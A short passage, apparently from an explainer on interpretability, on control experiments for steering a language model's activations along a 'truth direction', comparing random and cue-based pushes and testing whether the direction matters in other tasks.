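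These experiments also need controls, in which the experimenter pushes the activations equally far in random directions and along a direction for each suspected cue, such as compliance. If those pushes change the answers as much as a push along the truth direction does, the effect isn't specific to truth. If only the truth direction has this effect, the model probably uses the information along it to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". To find out whether the model also uses that information to set the temperature of an oven, the experimenter would have to repeat the push during that task.
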